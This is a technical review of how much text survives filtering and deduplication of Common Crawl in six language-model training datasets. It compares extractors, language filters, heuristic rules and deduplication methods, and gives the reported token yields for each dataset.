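# How many tokens survive the filtering of Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama-V2, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM

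## What a token yield counts, and the totals reported

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, free to download, that has been growing since 2007. Most public training sets for language models start from it. Builders discard most of the archive, including pages in unwanted languages, menus, error messages, spam, and copies of text already kept. The yield is the number of tokens that remain, where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The published yields for six well-known datasets drawn from Common Crawl range from under 0.2 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

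Common Crawl releases its archive in snapshots, each from one crawl. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) puts that month's snapshot at 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB uncompressed (about 396 terabytes). Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new; the crawler had visited the other two thirds before. Snapshots also differ in size. *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) reports 2.61 billion pages, while Common Crawl's count for October 2026 is 2.16 billion, about a sixth fewer. Multiplying one snapshot's yield by the number of snapshots can therefore give the wrong total.

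The choice of text extractor changes the token count before any filter runs. Common Crawl's WARC files hold the raw pages, including their HTML, and its WET files hold plain text already extracted from them. For August 2026, the compressed WARC files take up 84.78 TiB and the WET files 5.84 TiB, so starting from WET means processing much less data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too much menu and boilerplate text in the WET files and used the WARC files instead.

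A token count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Models use different tokenizers, and the same page can produce more tokens under one than under another. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report that the web part of their corpus contains 9,812 gigabytes, 1,928 billion words, and 2,479 billion tokens under the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models. That is roughly 1.3 tokens per word and 4 bytes per token, and these ratios are useful for checking other reported totals.

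### Retention, and the units it comes in

The arithmetic of a yield is simple:

yield = pool × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The pool is the extracted text that a team selects from. Each r is a stage retention rate, the share of a stage's input that remains after it. The product of these rates is the cumulative retention, the share of the original pool that remains after the last stage.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports each removal as a share of the documents that reach that stage. Its blocklist of web addresses and its language filter leave 48% of documents. Fixed rules on length, repetition and similar features then remove about half of those, and deduplication removes about half of the rest, leaving a little over a tenth of the original documents. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead reports each removal as a share of the original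 documents, so a late stage can look mild in its diagram even where it discards most of what reaches it.

The formula also requires every rate to be in the same unit, but published rates often use different units. The RefinedWeb diagram switches from shares of documents to shares of tokens after the language filter. Soldaini and colleagues report the rate for one stage in bytes, another in characters, and others in paragraphs or documents.

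The share of Common Crawl that survives filtering depends on the unit counted and the starting point, as C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, shows. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues made C4 from the April 2019 snapshot and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). A later audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), reports that the snapshot's English pages came to 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens before any other filter. C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. A third of the documents survived but only a ninth of the tokens, because C4's rules delete single lines as well as whole pages and the average document shrank from about 1,270 tokens to 430. Raffel and colleagues put Common Crawl's monthly text in all languages at around 20 terabytes, and C4's 750 gigabytes is about 4% of that.

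### The reported totals

The table compares C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb, the web part of Dolma (version 1.6), DCLM-Baseline and RedPajama-V2. DCLM-Baseline is the finished dataset of Li and colleagues, and *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V2. Deduplication scope is the set of pages within which a team looked for duplicates. CCNet is an existing pipeline that strips repeated paragraphs, identifies languages and sorts pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. A Bloom filter is a compact record of text already seen. Trafilatura and resiliparse are programs that extract text from HTML.

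| Dataset | Reported tokens | Snapshots | Languages | Tokenizer | Text source | Deduplication and its scope | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156B (2021 audit; original paper gives about 750 GB) | 1 (April 2019) | English | Probably spaCy, for the audit | WET | Three-sentence spans, whole dataset | All; first as scripts, then as a full copy |
| RefinedWeb | about 5T | All up to early 2023 | English | Not given with the total | WARC, trafilatura | Within each of 100 parts; addresses already kept dropped from later parts | 600B |
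| RedPajama-V2 | 30.4T (English 20.5T) | 84 (2014 to April 2023) | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian | Mistral, estimated from a sample | WET, through CCNet | Identical documents, across all snapshots | All, including the raw pool |
| Dolma, web part | 2.28T or 2.48T | 25 (2020 to 2023), in part | English | Llama | WET, through CCNet | Paragraphs within groups of shards (CCNet); then addresses, pages and paragraphs, re-crawls included | All |
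| FineWeb | 15T | 96 | English | GPT-2 | WARC, trafilatura | Each snapshot separately | All |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8T | All before 2023 | English | GPT-NeoX (stated for the pool) | WARC, resiliparse | Near-duplicate text, by Bloom filter | All, including the pool |

RedPajama-V2 has the largest total, 30.4 trillion tokens, but that covers five languages, and English accounts for 20.5 trillion. The text is also only lightly cleaned. Weber and colleagues dropped the pages least like Wikipedia and removed exact copies, then attached quality measurements to the rest so that others could filter it. The dataset is therefore closer to a pool to filter from than to a finished training set. FineWeb's comparison of public datasets lists it at 20 trillion tokens and Li and colleagues list it at 30 trillion, probably because the first figure counts only English.

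RefinedWeb's builders reported 5 trillion tokens but released only a random extract of 600 billion, and had no plans to share the rest. Later papers tend to list the extract as though it were the full dataset. Li and colleagues give its size as 600 billion tokens, Soldaini and colleagues as 580 billion, and the FineWeb paper as 500 billion. None of these figures is comparable with FineWeb's 15 trillion, which counts the full dataset.

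Dolma's builders met their target of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. They assumed that cleaning would shrink the text at least tenfold and downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as the target required, so the total doesn't show how much text 25 snapshots can yield. The paper gives two figures for the web part, 2.28 trillion tokens in the text and 2.48 trillion in the overview table. Soldaini and colleagues added a reprocessed copy of C4 to their web data, which may explain most of the 200-billion-token gap, though C4 is a little too small to explain all of it.

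FineWeb has almost a hundred times as many tokens as C4, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of snapshots. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens come from 96 snapshots, or about 156 billion per snapshot, which is what C4 got from its single snapshot. The match is partly luck, since the two datasets used different tokenizers and quite different filters. The comparison also favors FineWeb, because a page that the crawler visited in ten snapshots can be counted ten times in its total.

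FineWeb has grown since its 2024 paper reported 15 trillion tokens. In January 2025, Hugging Face, the company behind the dataset, added eight snapshots covering May to December 2024. A later correction added about 400 billion tokens, according to the change log on the dataset card, which also lists the new snapshots (Hugging Face, 2024).

### One dataset, five sizes

C4 hasn't changed since 2019, but published counts of its tokens differ. The count is 156 billion in the audit, 160 billion in Li and colleagues, 172 billion in the FineWeb paper, 175 billion in both Weber and colleagues and Soldaini and colleagues, and about 360 billion in the RefinedWeb paper.

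People may have counted different variants of C4, but that probably doesn't explain the increase from 156 to 175 billion tokens, because Weber and colleagues name the copy they used, and it is the standard English one. The group that audited C4 also hosts a version without the blocklist, the step that removes any page containing a listed obscene word. That version has 198 billion tokens, which matches none of the later figures.

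A difference in tokenizers is the more likely explanation. The audit used spaCy, a language-processing library whose tokenizer splits text into words and punctuation marks, for its breakdown by web domain. If the 156 billion figure also comes from spaCy, a model's tokenizer should give a somewhat higher count because it breaks rarer words into pieces, and 172 and 175 billion are 10% and 12% higher. The FineWeb team used GPT-2's tokenizer for its own data and presumably for C4 as well, but the paper doesn't specify the tokenizer for the 172 billion figure. The 160 billion figure looks like 156 billion rounded.

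The choice of tokenizer can't explain the figure of 360 billion. It would mean about 2 bytes per token across C4's 750 gigabytes, whereas Dolma's web text has 4 and a count of 175 billion for C4 gives 4.3. (The audit lists C4 at 305 gigabytes, but that must be a compressed size, since otherwise its English words would average under two letters.) The RefinedWeb paper gives neither a tokenizer nor a source for the figure. C4 has 365 million documents, so somebody may have copied the wrong column, but that is a guess. The same table's entries for OSCAR, another web corpus, are described as word counts multiplied by 0.75, the average number of words per token. Converting words to tokens requires dividing by that number, so if the description is accurate, those entries are too low by over 40%. For English text, a difference of about 10% between two counts is normal when the tokenizers differ,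 but a factor of two is a reason to distrust one of the counts.

### The size of the pool

Two teams have also published totals for the pool before most of the filtering. DCLM-Pool, which Li and colleagues extracted from every crawl before 2023, has 200 billion documents and 240 trillion GPT-NeoX tokens. The raw text of RedPajama-V2 has 113.3 billion documents and about 123.7 trillion Mistral tokens, estimated from a sample of 100 million documents. Both totals include repeated copies of pages that appear in more than one snapshot.

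DCLM-Pool has 1.94 times as many tokens as the second pool, mostly because it includes more pages. It has 1.77 times as many documents, but its average document is only a tenth longer, at 1,200 tokens against 1,090.

That suggests language filtering contributes to the gap. Weber and colleagues kept five languages, whereas Li and colleagues applied no language filter at this stage. RedPajama-V2 has 87.5 billion English documents. In the processed Common Crawl data behind RefinedWeb, 58% of documents were English. If the same share applied here, 87.5 billion English documents would imply about 150 billion in all languages. A total of 200 billion would require an English share of 44%, which is plausible, since Dolma's language filter kept only 38% of its text by size. The missing languages could therefore account for anything from under half of the gap in documents to all of it. The periods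 covered also differ, since RedPajama-V2 leaves out the crawls before 2014 and includes the first months of 2023.

The near-equal length of the documents is more surprising, because the two teams prepared their text differently. Li and colleagues ran their own extractor over the HTML, which leaves out much of the menu text that WET files retain. Weber and colleagues started from WET files but passed them through CCNet. In Dolma's run of that pipeline, removing repeated paragraphs eliminated about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation. Both methods strip boilerplate, and their effects on document length may be roughly equal. The size of each effect is unmeasured, because the two totals don't come from the same snapshots processed both ways. The effect of the tokenizers is also unmeasured, and it could be considerable in DCLM-Pool, which includes many more languages.

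A retention rate applies only to the pool it was measured on. DCLM-Baseline keeps 1.6% of the tokens in DCLM-Pool. RedPajama-V2 keeps 30.4 trillion tokens, or 25% of its raw text, partly because its cleaning was light and partly because the raw total already excluded other languages and repeated paragraphs. Applying the 1.6% rate to RedPajama-V2's raw pool would predict about 2 trillion tokens, half of what Li and colleagues obtained from DCLM-Pool with the same filters.

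## Extracting text and filtering by language and rules

An extractor that keeps all the text in a page's HTML, including cookie notices, sidebars and footers, produces a much larger pool than one that looks for the main content.

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, measured the difference on Portuguese pages, which make up about 2% of a typical snapshot. Keeping all the text in the HTML gave about 100 billion tokens per snapshot, and trafilatura gave 45 billion. The team continued training TinyLlama, a small English model, on each version. The trafilatura version led to better scores on 14 Portuguese tasks, despite having about 55 billion fewer tokens per snapshot. The 45 billion figure is rough, though, because the finished dataset, ClassiCC-PT, averages 42 billion tokens per snapshot even after deduplication removed 40% of the pages.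 Either the duplicates were very short pages, or the team calculated the 45 billion at a later stage than the paper suggests.

For English, Li and colleagues compared WET text with the output of trafilatura and resiliparse. They applied RefinedWeb's rules to all three and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered set. Their main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. WET text scored 20.7, resiliparse 24.1 and trafilatura 24.5. They chose resiliparse for DCLM because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

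### Combining extractors

Two extractors can yield very different numbers of tokens and still produce text that trains equally good models. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same raw pages through resiliparse, trafilatura and an older extractor, jusText, then put each version through the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. Resiliparse ended with 193 billion tokens, trafilatura with 135 billion and jusText with 124 billion. Averaged over three small training runs, models trained on the resiliparse and trafilatura versions scored within 0.3 points of each other, well within the run-to-run noise.

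The choice of extractor also affected which pages survived, and 61% of the pages that survived with at least one extractor survived with only one. Rules and quality classifiers use only the extracted text, so a page can pass with one extractor and fail with another. The retention rates in the yield formula therefore aren't independent, because changing the extractor changes the rate of every later stage.

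Li, Gardner and colleagues used this to raise the yield by keeping one version of every page that survived with any of the three extractors. In their largest test, on a sample of about a fifteenth of DCLM-Pool, resiliparse alone yielded 386 billion tokens and the combination yielded 565 billion, or 46% more. Loosening the quality threshold for trafilatura and jusText from the top 11% of pages to the top 15% brought the total to 662 billion, 71% more than resiliparse alone. Some of the extra text was duplicated because they had deduplicated each version separately. A second round of deduplication removed 7–8% of the combined tokens, which leaves a gain of up to 58%.

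The larger dataset matched the original on an updated version of CORE (47.6 against 47.4) but scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (50.8 against 52.9). Loosening the threshold for resiliparse until it yielded 650 billion tokens lowered the MMLU score further, to 47.4. Combining extractors is therefore the better way to get more text from the same pages, if a team can run three extractors over the archive. The gain could be smaller on the whole of Common Crawl, where a second deduplication pass would have more copies to find.

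Another way to raise the yield is to extract more text from each page. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to label each block of a page as main content or not. Running it on every page would take too much compute, so they grouped pages built from the same template, ran the model on one page per group, and turned its labels into rules for the others. They had to run the model on only 0.4% of pages.

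They processed two snapshots from 2023 this way and again with trafilatura, and applied identical filters and deduplication to both versions. The new extractor yielded 372 billion tokens and trafilatura 317 billion, a difference of 17%. In a sample of 800,000 page pairs, taken before filtering, the new extractor's documents were 1.16 times as long on average. Nearly all of the gain therefore probably comes from longer documents, with few extra pages. Models trained on 62 billion tokens of each version averaged 50.8% and 49.7% on 13 benchmarks, so the extra text did no harm and may have helped a little. (The 7.3 trillion tokens in the paper's title cover many languages, so they aren't comparable with either yield.)

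### Language

For an English dataset, the language filter usually removes more data than any other step before deduplication. Most teams use a small fastText classifier, which predicts a page's language and gives the prediction a score between 0 and 1. RefinedWeb and FineWeb require a score of at least 0.65 for English, and Dolma requires 0.5.

DCLM's English filter removed 50.8% of the original documents, and RefinedWeb's language and address filters together removed 52%. Dolma lost more, 61.7% of its bytes, despite its looser threshold. *OBELICS* (2023), which describes a dataset of web pages with their images, reports a loss of 63.6% of 41.2 billion documents.

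The period covered is a likely reason for the difference. Dolma and OBELICS both drew on 25 snapshots from early 2020 to early 2023, while DCLM and RefinedWeb used the whole archive up to about the same date. If the older snapshots contain a larger share of English, the four figures are consistent, and 36–38% is a better starting point than DCLM's 49% for estimating the English yield of a recent snapshot. Differences in extraction may also explain part of the gap.

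Dolma's paper also reports a much higher loss for the CCNet pipeline, which cut the text by 84.2%, from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes. That figure includes the removal of repeated paragraphs, so it overstates how much text the language filter removed.

Filters on web addresses remove much less. DCLM's filter removed 0.8% of documents. The RefinedWeb team blocked 4.6 million domains, mostly adult or fraudulent sites, and scored other addresses by the words in them. They also left out Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sites, because they expected users to add those sources separately.

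### Rules

Many of the rules in these pipelines come from MassiveText, the dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher model. Soldaini and colleagues list the versions they used for Dolma, which remove a page if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if its median word is shorter than 3 characters or longer than 10, or if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point. A page must also contain at least two of eight common words, such as "the" and "with", which lists of keywords often don't. Other rules remove repetitive pages, including those where duplicates make up more than 30% of the lines.

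The table gives removal rates as shares of the text the rules were applied to. The DCLM figure is calculated from its published shares of original documents.

| Dataset | Rules | Removed | Unit | Earlier cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | MassiveText, plus line corrections | about 50% | documents or tokens | Language |
| DCLM | RefinedWeb's, reproduced | 59% | documents | Language |
| Dolma | MassiveText | 15% | characters | Language, repeated paragraphs |
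| Dolma | C4's punctuation rule, adapted | 23% | characters | Language, repeated paragraphs |
| ClassiCC-PT | MassiveText | about 20% | documents | Language, near duplicates |
| ClassiCC-PT | C4's, in part | about 43% | documents | Language, near duplicates |
| FineWeb | C4's, without punctuation | about 7% | tokens | Language, MassiveText rules, near duplicates |
| FineWeb | Three new rules | about 22% | tokens | As above, plus C4's other rules |

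Closely related rules removed between 15% and 59% of the data, partly because some figures count documents and others count characters. Very short pages are numerous but contain little text, so removing them reduces the document count much more than the character count. The order of the stages also affects the share removed. In Dolma, CCNet had already deleted most of the repeated headers and menus that would have triggered the MassiveText rules. RefinedWeb and DCLM applied their rules before deduplication, and their rule sets were larger.

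A page can break both of Dolma's sets of rules, so together the two sets removed between 23% of characters, if the overlap was complete, and 38%, if there was none. Dolma's filters for toxic sentences and personal information removed about 1% more.

DCLM's rules removed 28.5% of the original documents and left 19.9%. The filters for page length, repetition and word removal account for 19.5 percentage points of that loss, with the largest at 9.6. Smaller checks on features such as word length and ellipses account for the other 9.0. The word-removal filter is probably DCLM's version of RefinedWeb's line correction, which deletes stray lines such as navigation buttons and counts of likes, and drops the whole page if this would delete more than 5% of it. Each page counts only against the first rule that removes it, so a different order would change this split but barely change the total.

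RefinedWeb kept slightly more, with 48% of documents remaining before the rules and 23% after them. In the caption to their diagram, Penedo and colleagues write that 24% of the remaining documents were discarded for poor quality and 12% for being duplicates, but judging by the text of the paper, those are roughly the shares of the original that were left. Reading them as removal rates would imply that 32% of documents survived the whole pipeline, nearly three times the real share. The diagram also switches from counting documents to counting tokens. If the switch applies to the 23%, that figure is a share of documents multiplied by a share of tokens, and it isn't exact for either.

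The rates for a more recent dataset are lower. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the training data for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also built Dolma. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, through 2024, and had 38.8 billion (15.4%) left after filtering by language and rules. At DCLM's rate they would have kept about 50 billion, although they used DCLM's extractor and followed its rules closely. They used a longer list of blocked addresses and added checks on individual sentences, and the newer snapshots may also contain less English. The language filter ran after most of the rules, so the total doesn't show how much each removed.

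Rules written for English can have different effects on other languages. On Portuguese text, Almeida and colleagues found that the MassiveText rules cut their dataset from 120 billion tokens to 93 billion and made the trained model slightly worse. The stricter C4 rules improved the model until training had used all the remaining text once and began to repeat it. The team suspected that the MassiveText rules did poorly because the model was small and new to Portuguese.

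### C4's punctuation rule and FineWeb's replacements

C4's rules delete lines that are too short, don't end in a punctuation mark, or mention JavaScript or cookie policies. They also drop whole pages that are too short or that contain a curly bracket (a sign of code), "lorem ipsum" or a word from a blocklist. The blocklist alone removed about 21% of tokens, judging by the size of the version made without it.

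Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules while building FineWeb. Their URL, language and MassiveText filters had left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, and deduplication within each snapshot had reduced that to 20 trillion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained on this text still did worse than models trained on C4. The team therefore applied C4's rules to the April 2019 snapshot, C4's source, and trained models on the results.

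The punctuation rule gave the largest improvement of any single rule, but it removed about 30% of tokens. The rule on word lengths removed 4.3%, the curly bracket rule 2.8%, and the rules on JavaScript, policies and filler text less than 0.5% each. Together, all the rules except punctuation removed about 7% and improved results more than the punctuation rule alone. The team adopted those and rejected the punctuation rule, which would have removed about 6 trillion tokens across the dataset.

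These losses of 30% and 7% would together leave about 65% of the tokens, so they look too small to explain why C4 kept only a ninth of the tokens in that snapshot's English pages. C4's rules probably had much less to remove in FineWeb's test, because trafilatura, the MassiveText rules and deduplication had already cleaned the text. Raffel and colleagues started from WET files, in which menus add many lines without a period. C4's total loss also includes what the blocklist and deduplication removed.

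Soldaini and colleagues made the opposite choice for Dolma and used a punctuation rule. In their tests, the rule alone beat both the full set of C4 rules and the full set of MassiveText rules, and combining it with MassiveText's worked best. Losing text mattered less to them because they were using only part of Common Crawl, while the FineWeb team was already using every available snapshot. Dolma's rule may also be milder than C4's. According to the paper's main text, it deletes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, but according to the datasheet, it drops a page when more than half of its lines don't end in punctuation.

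The FineWeb team then looked for rules that would remove less text. They calculated more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of one 2013 snapshot, picked out values that were more common in the worse version, and tested the resulting 16 rules by training models. They kept three, each of which drops whole pages:

- pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens)
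- pages where duplicated lines make up at least 10% of the characters (12.5%)
- pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%)

The three rates add up to 26%, but the rules together removed about 22%, because some pages break more than one. The average benchmark score rose by about 1%. The dataset now did better than C4 and lost less text than the original punctuation rule would have removed.

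The published rates can be checked against FineWeb's final size:

20 trillion × 0.93 × 0.78 = 14.5 trillion

The team reported 15 trillion tokens. Rounding could explain the whole difference, since a starting total of 20.5 trillion would give 14.9 trillion. The agreement is still somewhat surprising, because the team measured both removal rates on the April 2019 snapshot alone and then applied the rules to all 96 snapshots. That snapshot seems to have been fairly typical, at least for text that had already passed the earlier filters.

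## Removing duplicates

The number of tokens lost to deduplication depends mainly on whether a team looks for copies within each snapshot or across all of them. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion of FineWeb's 36 trillion filtered tokens. When Penedo and colleagues used the same method across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion remained.

Copies come from the crawler's repeat visits, from mirror sites and from addresses that differ only in a tracking code. The largest clusters of copies are boilerplate. The eight largest that Penedo and colleagues found for RefinedWeb each contain hundreds of thousands of pages. They include cookie notices, "domain for sale" pages and a notice asking visitors to turn on JavaScript.

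### Exact matches and Bloom filters

The simplest method finds identical text. A program computes a hash of each page, a short number that depends only on the text, and drops any page whose hash it has already recorded. Changing one character changes the hash, so a page that displays today's date won't match yesterday's copy. *LSHBloom* (2024), a paper on more efficient deduplication, says that CCNet hashes single lines instead of whole pages. This finds menus repeated across pages that otherwise differ.

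A Bloom filter stores such a record in less memory. It starts as a long row of zeros. For each text, several hash functions each pick a position in the row. If all of those positions already hold a 1, the program treats the text as a duplicate. Otherwise it sets them to 1 and keeps the text. The filter never misses a text it has recorded, but it can falsely match a new text if earlier texts happen to have set all of its positions to 1. For a false-match rate ε, the best number of hash functions is −ln ε / ln 2, or about seven at 1%.

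Li and colleagues extended the filter to near duplicates for DCLM. Their program splits a page into paragraphs and each paragraph into overlapping runs of 13 tokens, then looks up every run in the filter. If the share of a paragraph's runs already in the filter exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the paragraph. If the share for the whole page exceeds the threshold, it deletes the page. A single false match rarely changes the result. In the paper's example, a page has 100 runs, 60 of them already in the filter, and the threshold is 80%. With a 1% false-match rate, the chance of wrongly deleting that page is below one in 100 million.

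Memory is the main constraint. Li and colleagues calculate that a filter for 1 trillion tokens would need 6.5 terabytes to have practically no false matches, or about 1.1 terabytes with a 1% error rate. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) gives a similar figure, 1.5 terabytes and 933 CPU hours for 1.4 trillion tokens. At that rate, a single filter for FineWeb's 36 trillion tokens would need almost 40 terabytes. Recording whole pages takes much less memory, about 1.2 bytes per page, so the 113 billion documents of RedPajama-V2 would fit in roughly 140 gigabytes. This helps explain why teams often search the whole collection for identical pages but search for near duplicates only within parts of it.

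### Suffix arrays

Suffix arrays are used to find passages that recur in otherwise different pages. To build one, a program joins all the pages into one long text and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Repeated passages are then next to each other in the list, so the program can find them by comparing neighbors.

For RefinedWeb, the program cut every copy, including the first, of any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once. It then dropped pages with fewer than 20 characters left. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept at least one copy and set the minimum passage length at 500 bytes. The method needs the whole text in memory, so the RefinedWeb team rented machines with up to 2 TiB.

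### MinHash

MinHash finds pages that are similar as a whole. It represents each page as a set of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The similarity s of two pages is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both.

Comparing every pair of pages directly would take far too long, so the program compares short signatures instead. For FineWeb it works as follows:

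1. Split the page into overlapping runs of five words.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to every run, and for each function keep only the smallest value.
3. Divide the 112 values into 14 buckets of 8.
4. Treat two pages as duplicates if all 8 values agree in at least one bucket.

The chance that two pages have the same smallest value for one function equals s. All 8 values in a bucket therefore agree with probability s⁸, and no bucket agrees with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The chance of catching the pair is:

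P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 buckets of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff but takes much more computing. The appendix of the paper has these numbers right, but the main text has 20 buckets of 450, which would miss almost all duplicates except identical pages. The table compares the two settings.

| Similarity of the pair | Caught by FineWeb's setting | Caught by RefinedWeb's setting |
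|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The program then joins matching pairs into clusters and keeps one page from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have less in common. A large cluster can therefore include pages that aren't close copies of the one that survives. To guard against this, Ettinger and colleagues calculated the actual similarity of the pages within each cluster. The RefinedWeb team skipped that check because they had plenty of text and cared more about catching duplicates.

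The methods differ more in what they count as a duplicate than in how they affect models. Li and colleagues compared their Bloom filter with MinHash followed by suffix arrays. The resulting models scored within 0.2 points of each other on CORE. In small tests for RefinedWeb, removing repeated passages raised the average score from 43.5 to 47.2, MinHash alone raised it to 46.6, and the two together raised it to 47.1.

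### One snapshot or all of them

Removing duplicates reduced FineWeb from 20 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, so each surviving text had appeared roughly five times across the snapshots on average, weighted by tokens. The number of copies varies widely, since some pages appear in one snapshot and others in dozens.

Global deduplication didn't produce better models, though the FineWeb team had expected it to. The team trained models on 350 billion tokens sampled from each version. Models trained on the 4-trillion-token version were barely better than those trained on text with no deduplication, and far worse than those trained on RefinedWeb. The 20-trillion-token version matched RefinedWeb, so the team kept it.

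To find out why, the FineWeb team looked at one of the oldest snapshots, 2013-48. Their global search had started with the newest snapshot and worked backward, so an old page survived only if nothing similar appeared later. In 2013-48, it kept 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. (The paper puts the kept share at 10%, but these figures give 6%.) The team then deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on those did better than one trained on the 31 billion. The surviving text also had more ads, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

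This is good evidence that the text left in an old snapshot after global deduplication is poor. It is weaker evidence against global deduplication itself, because the better text was removed from 2013-48 only when a similar page survived in a newer snapshot. However, deduplication reduces a good page that stays online for ten years from many copies to one, while a spam page that the crawler saw once keeps its single copy, so spam makes up a larger share of what is left. Stricter filtering could correct that, and so could deliberately repeating the pages that had many copies.

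The training runs were also too short to test the main argument for global deduplication, which is that models shouldn't be trained on the same text too often. A sample of 350 billion tokens is under 2% of the 20 trillion, so a text with five copies has less than a 1% chance of appearing in it more than once. The comparison therefore mostly measured the effect of the mix of pages. Training on all 20 trillion tokens would involve far more repetition.

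The team also tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, starting from the 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one page per web address left 5.6 trillion, and removing repeated lines left between 2.9 and 4.4 trillion, depending on the rule. All four made the models worse. The drop to 5.6 trillion suggests that most copies across snapshots are repeat visits to the same address, though this method also discards pages whose content had changed between visits.

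### Splitting the data into shards

Many teams lack the computing resources for a global search, so they look for duplicates only within shards, or slices of the data. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a global MinHash search that needed 1.4 terabytes of memory at its peak, even though it covered only RedPajama-V2's much smaller predecessor, which had 1.2 trillion tokens.

The effect of sharding depends on how many copies a text has. Suppose a cluster of c copies spreads at random over S shards. A given shard receives none of them with probability (1 − 1/S)ᶜ. Each shard that receives at least one copy keeps exactly one, so the expected number left is:

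copies left = S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᶜ)

| Copies in the cluster | Left with 10 shards | Left with 32 shards | Left with 100 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 31 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Deduplicating each of 100 shards separately removes 99% of the copies of a cookie notice that appears 10,000 times, but almost none of the copies of an article that appears five times. Likewise, deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves most copies from repeat visits to a page, since they are usually in different snapshots.

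RefinedWeb removed duplicates separately within 100 parts, each containing a hundredth of every snapshot. This alone would have left nearly all the small clusters of duplicates in place, so RefinedWeb also kept a list of the web addresses it had already accepted and dropped them from every later part. That removed most repeat crawls of the same page, but not copies of an article on different sites.

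MinHash alone cut RefinedWeb by nearly 40%, and all the deduplication together cut it by about half. That seems too little to explain the final size. At that rate, RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens would have been about 10 trillion before deduplication, whereas FineWeb had 36 trillion at that point, from many of the same snapshots and with similar filters. RefinedWeb also has only about 10 billion documents, or 5% of the 200 billion in DCLM-Pool, which covers nearly the same period. The published rate may leave out most of the pages removed because their web address was repeated. The team saved intermediate results for only about 5% of the data, and if those came from the first few parts, the list of addresses to check against would still have been short.

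A French dataset shows the effect of sharding. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) started with the French part of RedPajama-V2, including pages that its builders had left out of their main release. Rule-based filters reduced it to 3.5 trillion tokens. MinHash deduplication within each of ten splits cut that to 2 trillion, and a second pass across all the splits cut it to 822 billion. Stopping after the first pass would have left 2.4 times as many tokens.

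For the same figures, the formula predicts too many remaining tokens. The total fell by a factor of 4.3. If every text had had 4.3 copies, ten random splits should have left about 3 trillion tokens, but they left 2 trillion. This is probably because cluster sizes vary widely, and an average doesn't reflect how many duplicates the splits remove from huge clusters. The formula with an average cluster size therefore gives an upper limit on the number of tokens left after random splitting.

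### Removal rates in other datasets

The table shows what share of its input each stage removed. TxT360 is an English dataset with filters similar to FineWeb's. Godey and colleagues used it for their English text and report its removal rate, from which the starting size can be calculated.

| Dataset | Method | Scope | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | MinHash | Each snapshot | 36T tokens | 20T | 44% |
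| FineWeb, rejected version | MinHash | All 96 snapshots | 36T tokens | 4T | 89% |
| TxT360 | Near duplicates | All 99 snapshots | about 24T tokens | 4.83T | 80% |
| RedPajama-V2 | Identical pages | All 84 snapshots | 50.7T tokens | 30.4T | 40% |
| DCLM | Bloom filter, near duplicates | Shards | 19.9% of original documents | 13.7% | 31% |
| Olmo 3 | Identical pages | All 104 snapshots | 38.7B documents | 12.8B | 67% |
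| Olmo 3 | MinHash | 32 shards | 12.8B documents | 9.8B | 23% |

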